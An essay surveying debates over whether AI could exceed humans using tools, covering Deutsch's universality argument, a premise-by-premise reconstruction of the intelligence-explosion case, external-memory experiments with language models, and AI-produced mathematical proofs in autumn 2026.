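The demand on the mysterians is reasonable, given how confident McGinn is. But nobody can meet the opposite demand either, which is to show that some combination of tools will solve every problem. Boudry and colleagues concede that some parts of reality may never be fully known. Someone who expects AI to pull ahead has much less to prove than McGinn, because they need to show only that the tools people actually have will not be enough in the time available.

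If there are limits to knowledge, Boudry and colleagues expect them to be soft. Each advance would take more effort than the last, but people would never reach a point where they had to stop. Max Planck similarly described science as making larger demands on researchers with every advance. This seems more plausible than a hard limit, but people could still fall behind machines. If an AI's progress slowed less than ours, its lead would grow every year, even if no truth were closed to anyone.

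### Quantum mechanics as a test case

Quantum mechanics, the theory of matter and light at very small scales, is a good test of these distinctions because it is very accurate and strange. It assigns a complex number, called an amplitude, to each way an event can happen, and the square of the amplitude's magnitude gives a probability.

Suppose a photon can reach a detector by two routes, and the amplitude for each has a magnitude of 1/2. In quantum mechanics, the chance that the photon arrives is found by adding the amplitudes for the open routes and squaring the total. If an experimenter blocks one route, the chance is 1/4. With both open, it is 1 if the amplitudes are 1/2 and 1/2, but 0 if they are 1/2 and −1/2, so opening a second route can stop the photon from arriving at all. Someone relying on common sense would add the two chances of 1/4 and expect 1/2 in both cases.

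Physicists can calculate such results, and experiments confirm them, so they clearly have the theory. Yet Richard Feynman remarked that "nobody understands quantum mechanics". Boudry and colleagues see a dilemma here for the mysterians. If people are closed to the quantum world, then closure is compatible with extremely accurate science and is much less of a barrier than it sounded. If they are not, then bewilderment about consciousness is weak evidence that people are closed to it.

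The theory also depends on mathematics developed earlier for another purpose. Mathematicians introduced complex numbers in the sixteenth century to solve equations, and physicists used them to describe atoms more than three hundred years later.

Even the lack of intuition turns out to be partly curable. Students often start with the atom as a small solar system, learn where that picture fails, and move on to better ones. Waves are especially useful. For any wave, the spread in position (Δx) and the spread in wave number (Δk), which measures how tightly the crests are packed, obey

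Δx × Δk ≥ 1/2

In quantum mechanics a particle's momentum p is its wave number times a constant, ħ. Multiplying both sides by ħ gives Δx × Δp ≥ ħ/2, which is Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. A student with a feel for waves therefore gets some feel for the principle. Boudry and colleagues report that experts often sense a result is wrong before they can say why. Analogies can also build on earlier analogies. The solar system was itself hard to accept until Newton explained an orbit by imagining a cannonball fired from a very high mountain.

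The case of quantum mechanics supports all three distinctions, but it is one where people have already succeeded. A history of science can include only the theories that people were able to find. The basic rules of quantum mechanics are also short enough for a textbook. If Smith is right that some regularities have no short statement, we can learn little about them from success with a compact theory, however strange.

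### Minds without a fixed limit

Clark, who co-wrote *The Extended Mind*, takes the argument further in a chapter called "Mind Unlimited?". A cat's biology limits what it can understand, and no amount of training will teach it quantum theory. But people make tools that change what they can think, which in turn changes the tools they can make. Clark argues that by doing this repeatedly, people become a succession of different thinking systems, and that biology sets no limit on what the later ones can grasp.

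For example, someone who can only count on their fingers could not follow an explanation of calculus, but they could learn written numerals, then algebra, and then calculus. Clark's claim is about where such a succession can lead. It doesn't imply that people at one stage could understand what people at a much later stage know. If a superintelligence were ten stages ahead, people might be unable to follow its ideas now even if they could reach them eventually.

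Clark also counts generative AI among the tools, and expects future thinking to involve groups of people and AIs. He may well be right, but if a mind is unlimited because it includes AI, that doesn't show that people could keep up without AI. He also discusses the worry that people might gain ever more control over the world while losing a satisfying sense of why their methods work. This is psychological closure again, and it would matter a good deal to anyone who wants to understand the world as well as control it.

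### Deutsch and universal explanation

The physicist David Deutsch defends universality, the claim that humans can in principle understand anything that can be understood, given time and memory. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had suggested that some of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch rejects this with a dilemma, which Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* discusses critically. If human brains lack only speed and memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If brains lack something no machine could supply, Rees is saying that the world cannot be explained, which Deutsch considers no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

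The first half of the dilemma draws on the theory of computation. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can, because it can follow a description of the other machine one step at a time. Deutsch extends this to physics in an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website. He argues that some program could emulate whatever a physical object does, in as much detail as anyone likes, "provided it is given enough time and memory". An AI is a physical object, so a person with enough paper could, in principle, work through everything it does.

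The argument depends heavily on the proviso about time and memory. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) objects that Deutsch confuses an ideal capacity with actual performance. All universal computers can run the same programs given unlimited memory and time, but a home computer from 1982 is not as capable as a modern data center. No finite machine is strictly universal, since some programs will always be too large for it. The same is true of a person with a finite notebook and a finite life, and of any AI. People can always make more memory, as Deutsch could reply, but they can only make and read it at a limited rate. A person who carried out one step per second would need about 32,000 years for a trillion steps.

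Another difficulty is that a person can carry out a computation without understanding it. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but gives good answers to questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, with no idea what his answers mean. Somebody who emulated a superintelligence on paper could be in the same position. Deutsch regards creating explanations as an ability beyond computation, and he believes people have it in universal form. But if so, the theory of computation can't prove that they do, and universal computers provide only an analogy.

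The second half of the dilemma depends on an unsupported step from "people can't explain this" to "nothing can". McGinn holds that consciousness has an ordinary natural explanation that another kind of mind could find. Deutsch would say that a realm only superhumans can explain is as arbitrary as a Greek myth. That objection is fair if the existence of such a realm would make no observable difference. It would be much weaker if an AI kept making correct predictions from a regularity that no team of scientists could explain, though scientists might still explain it later.

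Deutsch guesses that a machine capable of real thought would also be a universal explainer, and so would differ from people only in speed and memory. If he is right, the gap between such a machine and people would not be like the one between people and chimpanzees, though the machine and people could still differ by any amount in how much they get done.

### Pen and paper on an internet forum

A writer using the name DragonGod made a similar case in a post on an internet forum. According to the post, if no human can fully grasp a concept, the likely reason is that it doesn't fit in human working memory, and people can get around that limit with pen and paper, a phone or a laptop. The post also claims that a person can learn to compute anything computable. DragonGod infers that an ordinary human is closer to the best possible superintelligence than to a honeybee, at least in the kind of thinking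 each can do.

One objection is that an ant's nervous system may also be a universal computer, yet this doesn't help the ant. DragonGod replies that people invented the idea of a universal computer, while nobody can teach an ant how one works. The important property is being a universal learner, which depends on how the brain learns as well as on what its cells could in theory compute.

One reader asked whether this is true of people with IQs of 70, 80 or 90. If universality is all or nothing, perhaps everyone has it, as Deutsch believes. Then a person who struggles with fractions would discover quantum physics if they never aged and had a laptop. Or perhaps only some people have it, and a few points of IQ separate those who can understand everything from those who can't. If universality instead comes in degrees, a machine might have more of it than the cleverest human.

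Human thought could have crossed a sharp threshold, as computing machines did. Boudry and colleagues point out that adding machines have rigid limits, but the computers that descend from them do not. Yet if nearly everyone is above the threshold, people above it still differ as much as an average student and a great mathematician. That difference determines which problems people actually solve, so a machine could be much further above the threshold than any person and have a very large advantage.

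Other readers doubted that people could tell whether they were universal. One asked which part of the argument a chimpanzee, shortly before humans arrived, could not have made while looking at an ant. Another compared thought to ways of writing numbers. Numerals without a decimal point or fraction bar can express every whole number, so someone who had met only whole numbers might think them complete, even though they cannot express one half. In the same way, a system can express everything its users have thought of and still leave things out.

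DragonGod agreed that an AI might soon solve problems that would take human scientists centuries, and called this powerful, but did not think the gap was as large as the one between chimpanzees and people. Several readers thought the distinction was unimportant in practice, because a machine that was only quantitatively better could still defeat everyone.

The post gives a separate reason to expect less from raw computing power, which is that many hard problems involve searching through possibilities that multiply at every step. With ten options at each step, a machine a million times faster can look only six steps further ahead. This is a real limit, but a better searcher doesn't have to try every option. With a trillion positions to examine, a player who considers ten options at each step can look 12 steps ahead, while one who can reliably narrow them to three can look 25 ahead. Knowing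 which options to ignore can help more than speed, and a notebook doesn't obviously provide that knowledge.

### The tools Chollet has in mind

Chollet's 2026 claim is more modest than Deutsch's claim that people can understand everything. Chollet says that external tools can mostly supply the recall, speed and working memory that machines will have. His case is good for some of these and weaker for others.

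Recall is the easiest ability for tools to supply, because a database keeps whatever is stored in it. But people have to know there is something to look up. A chemist won't search for the solution to her problem in a branch of mathematics she has never heard of, even though the library has the book. A mind that had learned everything in the library might notice the connection.

How much a tool speeds up a project depends on how much of the work it does. Suppose a project would take 1,000 hours by hand, of which 900 are calculation and 100 are deciding what to calculate and what the results mean. Software that calculates a thousand times faster cuts the 900 hours to less than one, but people still need 100 hours for the rest. An AI that did both parts a thousand times faster would finish in one hour, about a hundredth of the time people would take with the software.

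Working memory is the hardest to supply because, as Towell objects, a notebook only adds storage. A mechanic may also sense that an engine is about to fail without being able to say why. Towell suggests, more speculatively, that the mechanic's brain has registered a pattern too complex for conscious thought. If so, the mechanic can't write the pattern down in a notebook. Everyday hunches are weak evidence for this theory of the brain, but anyone who relies on external tools does need some way of getting the problem into them.

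People would still differ from dogs, because they could check any step of an argument that a superintelligence set out in steps, and they might work up to an unfamiliar concept as physics students work up to amplitudes. The defenders of tools have therefore shown that the limits of the unaided brain do not prove that any truth is permanently out of human reach, though they have not shown how long people would need to reach it.

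## The argument that AI would exceed humans with tools, premise by premise

Anyone who expects AI to surpass people with tools has to explain what the tools don't provide. Towell and Smith both try to do this in their replies to Chollet's March 2026 posts, but neither gives a complete argument. Towell comes closer, but doesn't discuss an intelligence explosion in the essay. The argument reconstructed below draws on several authors.

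1. A human brain can hold and relate only a few items at a time.
2. Tools get around this limit when a task splits into small steps, at some cost in time and errors.
3. Some valuable tasks do not split into small steps, or split only at a prohibitive cost.
4. AI can have a far larger capacity than people for both kinds of task.
5. People cannot make up the difference by using AI as one of their tools.

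If all five are true, there is a gap between AI and extended humans. Two more premises lead from the gap to an explosion.

6. Much remains to be gained above the human level.
7. The gain helps AI research enough for each generation of AI to build a substantially better one.

### Who holds which premises

Hardly anyone disputes the first two premises. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) even calls paper necessary for any computation of more than a few steps. Chollet can accept this, and he also grants much of premise 4 when he says that machines will have unlimited working memory. He disagrees with premise 3 because he thinks tools can give people most of what machines will have. He also doubts premise 6 because he thinks smart people are already fairly close to the upper bound of intelligence.

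Towell accepts the first four premises. The main example is protein folding, in which thousands of units in a chain affect one another at the same time. Towell also accepts a version of premise 5. Biologists can use the predictions of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system, but cannot follow how it reached them. Towell expects any tool that could follow the reasoning for them to be just as opaque. On premise 6, Towell concedes that people are near the limit at learning from few examples, but denies that this makes them nearly optimal at everything else.

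Smith offers premises 3 and 4 as a conjecture about cloud laws. He seems to reject premise 5, at least for practical purposes, because he imagines people using AI to control phenomena they never understand. He is not defending an intelligence explosion either, and in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) he doubts that debates about AI safety should center on whether one is near.

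Good's and Chalmers's older arguments depend on versions of both explosion premises, but not on any claim about human working memory. Bostrom, as quoted on the site organism.earth, calls humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". This is a striking way to put premise 6, but being first shows only that humans were smart enough to start, not how much more intelligent something else could be. Sotala argues more carefully in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepting that unpredictable environments limit what any intelligence can achieve but pointing out that people could still be far from the limit.

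*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), supports premises 4 and 6. They expect AI to have dramatically larger working memory than people, and expect this lead to widen as computers improve, because faster computers help AI more than they help people. They consider it unlikely that AI will level off near human intelligence, at least if groups of AIs count. They are noncommittal on premise 7, saying that AI that improves AI could lead to an explosion, run out of improvements fairly quickly, or do anything in between. Naam (2026) is more skeptical, and argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that an explosion is not imminent.

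### What the gap needs

The second premise is mostly a concession to Chollet, since the gap would be wider if tools were less useful than it assumes. But it also includes a drawback of using tools, which could produce a gap on its own. Even if Chollet is right that every task splits into small steps, an AI that took those steps a thousand times faster and with fewer mistakes would still be well ahead, though only in speed and accuracy.

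Premise 3 has a strong version and a weaker one. The strong version is that some tasks can't be split at all. Deutsch would reject this, because a patient person could in principle work through any computation on paper. The argument needs only the weaker version, which is that some tasks take too long when done in pieces. Suppose an outcome depends on 500 variables, and an expert takes one minute to judge whether a given combination of them matters.

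| Variables in each combination | Number of combinations | Working time for one expert |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 124,750 | about 1 year |
| 3 | 20.7 million | about 170 years |
| 4 | 2.6 billion | about 21,000 years |
| 5 | 255 billion | about 2.1 million years |

A team of ten thousand experts could judge every combination of four in about two years, but the combinations of five would take them more than two centuries. Nobody would finish the task, even though it divides perfectly into small, separate judgments that an expert can write down. Software could do it quickly if the experts could state what makes a combination matter. They might not be able to, and then the AI's advantage would have to come from finding the pattern without examining every combination, because examining them all soon takes too much computation even for a machine.

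Premise 4 is harder to assess than it looks. A language model's context window, the text it can take into account at once, can be as long as several books. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* classes context windows with paper, as working space separate from the program that uses it. If that is right, a long context window is a bigger notebook, and Towell's objection to notebooks applies to AI as well. *The Library Theorem* (2026) also warns against comparing context windows with human short-term memory, because the two work so differently. The length of the window is therefore a poor measure of how many things an AI can relate at once, which has to be tested directly.

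Relating more things may also take much more work. In the comments on *Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one reader suggests that this is why working memory is small. If a mind compares every item with every other, the work grows roughly with the square of the number of items, so going from five items to nine about triples it. If it has to try the items in every possible order, five items have 120 orders, nine have 362,880 (about 3,000 times as many), and twenty have more than two quintillion. A machine could easily handle the first kind of growth, but the second would soon exceed what any computer could do. Nobody in the discussion knew which better describes the brain, if either does.

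An AI that can handle more information at once may also think less well in some ways. Genewein and colleagues discuss Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep, simple models of the world because they can take in and pass on so little at a time. A machine without this limit might not develop such models. Towell also attributes human abstraction to this limit. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human writing seems to give AI at least some grasp of human abstractions, but they are unsure whether this is enough. If it is not, an AI could surpass people at tasks with many interacting parts but fall behind them at finding simple laws.

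Even if premises 3 and 4 are both true, AI might not be able to do the tasks that people cannot. If a task requires a mind to relate ten thousand quantities at once and the AI can relate only five hundred, neither the AI nor a person can do it. The argument works only if some valuable tasks are beyond humans with tools but not beyond AI. It should also give the AI tools, since the humans have theirs. *The Library Theorem* argues that a language model with an indexed external store can do exponentially better than either the model or the store alone, if it consults the store instead of relying on what it already seems to know. Tools can therefore increase the AI's lead as well as reduce it.

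Whether premise 5 is needed depends on which tools the extended human may use. Genewein and colleagues point out that people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it to do the task. To rule this out, they compare AI with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology of 2010. A superintelligence must reliably beat such a group at virtually every task, in perhaps a tenth of the time. Nobody in that group has modern AI, so the comparison doesn't need premise 5. The premise matters only if we ask whether people who have AI will keep up.

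A gap of this kind would not by itself make an AI superintelligent, because premise 3 concerns only *some* valuable tasks, while Bostrom's definition covers virtually all domains. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities, sometimes within one domain, and to make errors that few people would make. Such an AI could find a cloud law that no research institute could, and still need people to catch its mistakes.

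### What the explosion needs

An intelligence explosion does not require most of the premises about tools, because many fast copies of an AI only as good as a human researcher might start one. The table shows what happens to each conclusion if one premise is false and the others are true.

| Premise that is false | Effect on the gap | Effect on the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Brains relate few items | Loses its main support | Could still come from speed and numbers |
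| 2. Tools help when tasks split | Grows wider | Little effect |
| 3. Some tasks do not split affordably | Becomes a lead in speed and accuracy | Could still come from speed and numbers |
| 4. AI has far more capacity | Loses its support | Needs another source of improvement |
| 5. People cannot catch up by using AI | Closes for people who use AI | Could happen with people taking part |
| 6. Much remains to be gained | Stays small | Soon levels off |
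| 7. The gain helps AI research enough | Remains | Does not happen |

If premise 5 is false, scientists with AI can do whatever AI does alone. They could then use AI to build better AI, and an intelligence explosion might follow with humans in the loop. Those scientists would keep up with their machines, but everyone else would fall behind. This is the premise people are most likely to misread, because they may find it reassuring if it is false.

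Premise 6 is not fully independent of the gap. If AI can do valuable tasks that no group of people can, then people are not at the limit in every respect. But the gain above the human level could still be small, or confined to subjects such as turbulence that have little to do with designing AI. The explosion requires a large gain in the skills that AI research uses.

The discussion of *Superintelligence 5* gives a real example of a capability gap that led to no explosion. Companies and governments can already do far more than any one person, and they can reorganize themselves, hire better people and invest in research, but none has improved itself explosively. Nothing in the usual arguments for an explosion is obviously specific to software, so defenders of these arguments need to explain why they apply to AI but not to a company like Walmart.

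Programmers can copy an AI together with everything it has learned, and they can change its code. A company can't copy its best engineer, who has to teach colleagues slowly, in words. These advantages of AI come from copying and editing much more than from the size of working memory, so an argument for an intelligence explosion that rests on premises 1 to 4 probably rests on the wrong advantage.

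### Three forms of superintelligence

Suppose there is a gap. It could be a difference of degree, as between a slow runner and a fast one, or a difference of kind, as between running and flying. Bostrom's account of superintelligence leaves room for both. *Superintelligence 5* summarizes the three forms he describes:

- **Speed superintelligence** does what a human mind does, but faster.
- **Collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller minds that together outperform existing groups. It is especially good at tasks that people can divide into parts and do at the same time.
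- **Quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, so it can do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice.

The post compares gains in speed, numbers and quality to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better ones. These distinctions fit the argument's premises. Speed and numbers help with tasks that can be divided into parts, but if a task needs one mind to see how fifty things relate to one another, a million fast minds that can each relate only four may make no progress.

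Bostrom argues that any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually lead to the others. For example, a very fast mind could spend its extra time designing a smarter one. He therefore says that the forms differ in their "direct reach" but have the same "indirect reach". Humans would have the same indirect reach too if they could build a superintelligence of any form. This is a reason to specify the time and tools available before asking what a mind can do.

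One reader of the post, reasoning much as Deutsch does, suggested that a quality superintelligence might be only a much faster human. Another reader imagined a monkey with an unlimited computer. The monkey would know that it wanted bananas but could not work out which program to run to get them, because being able to run a program is different from being able to find the right one.

A third comment distinguishes speed from quality by the effects of improving each. One example is the problem of dividing the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A computer that is 10 percent faster solves every version of this problem slightly sooner. If the best fast method guarantees a result within 20 percent of the ideal, and somebody finds one that guarantees a result within 12 percent, the effect is less even. Anyone who needed to be within 15 percent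 may have faced an impossibly long search before, and can now finish in minutes. An improvement in quality can therefore suddenly make some impractical tasks easy, while leaving others unchanged.

### Talents that no human has

People can see at a glance that a cup is behind a book, although the brain does a great deal of unconscious work to produce that perception. Bostrom asks what similar talents a mind could have that no human has. He supports the idea with cases in which people lack a talent that most others have, such as autism spectrum disorders that impair social functioning. If lacking one specialized ability can make such a difference, perhaps all humans lack others that natural selection never favored.

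Yudkowsky's example is a "codic cortex", a part of the mind specialized for computer code as the visual cortex is for sight. One programmer in the discussion admitted to sometimes testing whether a loop should start at zero or one instead of working it out. A mind with a codic cortex would presumably see the answer directly, as we see that a door is open.

The codic cortex is easier to imagine than most unrealized talents, but it also shows how hard it can be to call such a talent a difference of kind. Programmers already know how to prove that code is correct. They rarely do, because finding and fixing errors afterwards takes less time and work. The codic cortex would make this slow, laborious process immediate. That would still matter a great deal to the intelligence explosion, since AI researchers write code.

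An AI might have a talent more foreign to humans, such as directly sensing how hundreds of variables interact. Tools can graph part of such a pattern, but a graph on a page has only a few dimensions. This talent would be stronger evidence of a difference in kind between AI and humans with tools, though nobody has shown that a mind could have it for patterns in general.

### The chimpanzee comparison

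Bostrom also illustrates quality superintelligence with animals. As Sotala explains the example, nonhuman animals do not reach human abilities even with intensive training. They can observe the same things as people but can't learn as much from them. If humans were to AI as chimpanzees are to humans, no amount of teaching would enable us to think what it thinks.

It is unclear how much of the human lead in this comparison comes from the individual brain. A person who grew up without language, teachers or tools would not invent algebra. Bostrom argues that better brains explain much of the difference, and points to the skills of isolated bands of hunter-gatherers, who manage without a large modern society. But as he acknowledges in a footnote, even an isolated band has learned from many earlier generations, so the evidence can't easily separate the effect of better brains from the effect of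 culture.

Chollet's side can use this point to argue that if people are ahead of chimpanzees mainly because they pool and store what they learn, they already have the decisive advantage, and AI would only have more of it. But the difference could still be large. Genewein and colleagues note that people have to pass on their culture through speech and writing, which carry little at a time, whereas AIs can share experience in bulk and start new copies with all of it. They think it plausible that the culture of superintelligent AIs would eventually evolve much faster than ours. So even if culture explains people's lead over chimpanzees, AI might gain a similar lead over people.

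A large difference of degree can have the same practical effect as a difference of kind. David Manheim observes that people can watch games by the program AlphaZero and broadly follow them, because superhuman chess is still chess. The loser of such a game may understand every move by the end but will still lose the next one. Manheim thinks superintelligence could instead become impossible to understand, and he suspects that the outcome depends on the domain. He is unsure whether AlphaGo's famous move 37 in Go was impossible for experts to understand in the terms they had, or was a new style that they have since learned.

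### Better equipment or a different kind of thinking

The opposing view is that "superintelligence" is a misleading name for ordinary intelligence with better equipment. Its supporters can point out that when researchers predict minds beyond human comprehension, the advantages they list are speed, memory, copying and wider knowledge. *AI as IA* (2025) observes that writers usually explain superintelligence as more of the same general intelligence that humans have. Supporters can also argue that outperforming people doesn't make something a superior mind, since nobody calls a calculator one for being better at arithmetic.

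A stronger version of this view is that any mind has exactly eight ways to deal with limited resources, missing information or conflicting demands. By improving itself, an AI could get faster and better at using them, up to a limit, but it could never find a ninth.

This is a useful check on imprecise claims, but the proposed limit is doubtful. If the eight ways are general enough to cover every possible mind, they presumably cover a chimpanzee's too. Two minds could then share all eight and still differ as much as a chimpanzee and a physicist do.

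Supporters of the view also say that a result should not count as intelligent if an AI cannot explain it to people even with unlimited time. This may be reasonable for a mathematical proof, whose purpose is partly to convince, but it is less reasonable for a prediction. Biologists can check by experiment whether AlphaFold has predicted a protein's structure correctly, even if nobody can follow how the program arrived at it.

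The equipment view does not imply that AI is safe, since a familiar mistake can do far more damage when a machine that controls a power grid makes it at high speed. It also does not rule out an intelligence explosion, because better equipment may be all that AI research needs. But if a superintelligence only has better equipment, people could in principle slowly check any piece of its reasoning. If it relates things in a way that no practical sequence of small steps can reproduce, people can only test its results.

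## Deduction that can be split into steps

Mathematics is the clearest case of hard thinking that breaks into small steps. Mathematicians usually prove a difficult theorem by proving smaller results, called lemmas, and combining them. This is modular deduction, reasoning split into steps or lemmas that people can do, check and store separately. It is the kind of reasoning where tools do most to make up for a small working memory.

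Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is a short example. It uses the lemma that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor. Take any finite list of primes, multiply them together and add 1. By the lemma, the result has a prime factor. That factor can't be on the list, because dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1. For example, if the list is 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, the result is 30,031, whose prime factors, 59 and 509, are not on the list.

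A reader following a proof that uses a lemma needs to know what the lemma states, but not how it was proved. Someone who proved the lemma last week and has since forgotten the proof can still use the lemma in other proofs. A theorem can therefore rest on a hundred lemmas without anyone having to think about all hundred proofs at once.

This works only if the lemma's statement contains everything that later steps need. If later steps often depend on details inside the lemma's proof, the reader has to keep going back to it, and the lemma saves the reader very little work.

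### Multiplication on paper

Multiplying 34 by 27 on paper shows how little the brain has to hold at any moment.

| Step | In the head | On the page afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 4 = 28 | 7 and 4, then a carried 2 | 8 |
| 7 × 3 = 21, plus 2 makes 23 | 7, 3 and the carried 2 | 238 |
| 2 × 4 = 8, one column to the left | 2 and 4 | 238 and 80 |
| 2 × 3 = 6, two columns to the left | 2 and 3 | 238 and 680 |
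| Add the two rows, column by column | Two digits and a carried 1 | 918 |

The brain also supplies the multiplication table and the rules for carrying, but these are the same for every problem. Multiplying two 100-digit numbers takes 10,000 single-digit multiplications and a lot of paper. But if the person adds the resulting rows two at a time, no step involves more than two digits and a carry.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* reduces the example to a man who can only add single digits and carry. To multiply 3 by 4, he writes down a running total and a counter, so he doesn't have to remember how far he has got. He keeps adding 3 to the total and 1 to the counter until the counter reads 4 and the total is 12. With more paper, he can multiply 34 by 27 in much the same way. Learning the multiplication table would make him faster, but he would only be storing answers he can already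 reach by adding.

The man and his paper work like a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a fixed, finite set of rules and reads and writes one symbol at a time on an unlimited tape. Larger problems need more tape and steps, but not more rules. This is the sound part of Deutsch's claim that a person with enough paper could work through any computation.

A person using pencil and paper still has to take every step, but a computer can take the steps too. Riegler (1998), in *The end of science: Can we overcome cognitive limitations?*, called deductions made this way "externalized deductions", which are not limited by our short-term memory or our slowness. He thought that human reasoning limits the narratives and mathematical models on which science has relied, and that computers would let science continue beyond this "cognitive barrier".

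Riegler's optimism goes with a modest view of science. He regards science as a way of organizing experience to make predictions, not as knowledge of what the universe is like. On that view, a deduction that nobody has followed is as good as any other if its predictions come true.

### The cost of a million steps

Splitting a proof into small steps makes each step easy, but someone still has to read them all. At ten seconds a step, a million-step proof takes about 2,800 hours to read, or roughly 350 eight-hour days.

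The reader would also make mistakes. Someone who misjudges one step in 10,000 would misjudge about a hundred in the whole proof. If a second reader's mistakes are independent of the first's, the chance that both misjudge the same step anywhere in the proof is only about 1 percent. In practice, they would probably make mistakes on the same hard steps, so the real chance is higher.

People can also divide the checking. A thousand readers could check a thousand steps each in under three hours. Together they would know that the proof was correct, but each would have read only a thousandth of it, and perhaps nobody would know why the theorem was true. Finding a proof is harder to divide, because nobody knows at the start which lemmas it will need.

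### Finding the right page

Many steps rely on earlier results, which someone has to look up. *The Library Theorem* calculates how many pages this requires reading. In an unordered pile of N pages, a reader looks at (N + 1)/2 pages on average to find the right one. If the store has an index with several levels, each dividing the pages into b smaller groups, the reader needs at most log_b(N) + 1 page reads, with the logarithm rounded up. For a million pages and b = 100, that is at most four reads, compared with an average of about half a million for the pile.

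The difference grows when the work adds to the store. Suppose a mathematician writes one page and looks up one page at each of a thousand steps. With an unordered pile, she reads about 250,000 pages, which takes 87 eight-hour days at ten seconds a page. With an index that branches ten ways, she reads at most 4,000 pages, which takes 11 hours.

*The Library Theorem* also reports experiments in which AI models had to find the value for a given key. The entries were stored ten to a page, and the model could see a page only by requesting it. With 500 entries in random order, GPT-4o-mini read a median of 21 pages. With an index, it read one. Sorting the entries without an index did not help, because the model lost track of which pages it had ruled out and again read 21. The more capable GPT-5.4 read five pages of the sorted store, which is about what a search that halves the remaining pages each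 time should take.

These figures slightly overstate the benefit of the index because they leave out the work of reading it. With 1,000 entries, the index was long enough that GPT-4o-mini had to search through it, and adding a second level of index solved this problem. The total saving was still large. With 2,000 entries, a typical search took 914,000 tokens (the fragments of words that language models process) without an index and 6,000 with one.

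Encyclopedia entries caused a different problem. With the two-level index, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 90 percent at 100 entries to 27 percent at 200. In most trials at 200, it used up its token allowance without reading a single page, because it kept trying to answer from what it had learned in training. GPT-4o-mini is old and weak by current standards, so newer models may not fail this way, but the arithmetic of piles and indexes applies to any reader, including a human.

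### How quickly the store answers

A well-organized external store can still be too slow to serve as working memory. Khan and Lipizzi (2026) argue in *Memory in the Loop* that a lookup must take far less time than a step of reasoning. They measured lookups of about 0.1 milliseconds for a store that runs inside an AI agent's own program. A lookup in a store that the agent reaches over the internet typically takes 110 milliseconds.

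To find out whether this difference matters, they had AI agents work through 24 security alerts in four batches. Half the alerts repeated earlier ones in new words. Each agent could see only its last four exchanges, so it forgot older work. Before an agent investigated an alert, a program checked the store to see whether the agent had already investigated it, but these checks could take no more than 100 milliseconds per batch. With the fast store, the agents repeated none of the 12 investigations. On average, they repeated about 1.5 when each check took an extra 15 milliseconds and 7.2 when it took an extra 110 milliseconds.

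The slow store never returned a wrong answer, but a single check took longer than the time allowed for a whole batch, so the checks didn't happen. The exact numbers depend on the time limit Khan and Lipizzi chose, and a longer limit would have allowed more checks. Still, anyone who thinks with a tool has some limit of this kind, because looking things up takes time away from reasoning.

They also give a formula for how many lookups a thinker can afford at each step:

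f = β/(1 − β) × r/c

Here r is the time one reasoning step takes, c is the time one lookup takes, and β is the share of the total time that lookups may use. If a step takes one second and lookups may use a tenth of the total time, an agent with the fast store can make about 950 lookups per step. A person who needs three seconds to find a line in a notebook can make about one lookup every 27 steps. Khan and Lipizzi conclude that Otto's notebook extends his long-term memory but is too slow to be working memory.

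Slow lookups hardly matter in long multiplication, because the digits are in plain view. But an argument is much harder to follow on paper if the reader has to turn back twenty pages at every step, even if each step is simple.

Speed doesn't guarantee that an agent will use its store well. In another of their experiments, a user planning a trip stated five requirements, which then scrolled out of the agent's view. Without memory tools, none of the four models recalled any of them. With the tools, they recalled between 3.6 and 4.8 on average. The store had lost nothing, but the agents had saved the same requirements several times in different words and could read only eight entries at once. Blocking the duplicates raised the averages to between 4.8 and 5. Telling the models to restate every requirement in every reply produced perfect recall, so a task this small doesn't need a store. Over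 a longer conversation, though, restating was less efficient than using the store.

### Proofs by AI in autumn 2026

Machines have now produced many long mathematical deductions. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems. In *Open No More* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted that the AI had solved under 10 percent of the problems OpenAI gave it. He thought that, if the proofs held up, his field had advanced more in a day than in the previous three decades.

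One of the results was about multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The school method takes about n³ multiplications for two n × n matrices, and researchers have spent decades lowering the exponent. As Gasarch recounts in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), Google DeepMind lowered it to below 2.37117 in August, and OpenAI lowered it to 2.25 in October. For n = 10,000, lowering the exponent from 3 to 2.25 reduces the count from a trillion to a billion, ignoring constant factors that can cancel the saving in practice. OpenAI formalized the October result in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its own language. In November, OpenAI proved that 2.25 is the lowest possible exponent. Gasarch had expected either further improvements or a long period without progress, and had never considered that anyone would prove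 2.25 optimal.

On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture. It concerns two quantities that look almost the same. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n table, each is a sum of n! products, or more than two quintillion products when n = 20. The minus signs allow a shortcut that computes the determinant in about n³ steps. Valiant conjectured that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent.

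Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that Anthropic's AI proved that any way of computing the permanent by addition and multiplication takes at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations, for some constant c. Since n^k equals 2^(k log n), and (log n)^(4/3) grows faster than log n, the number of operations eventually exceeds n^k however large k is.

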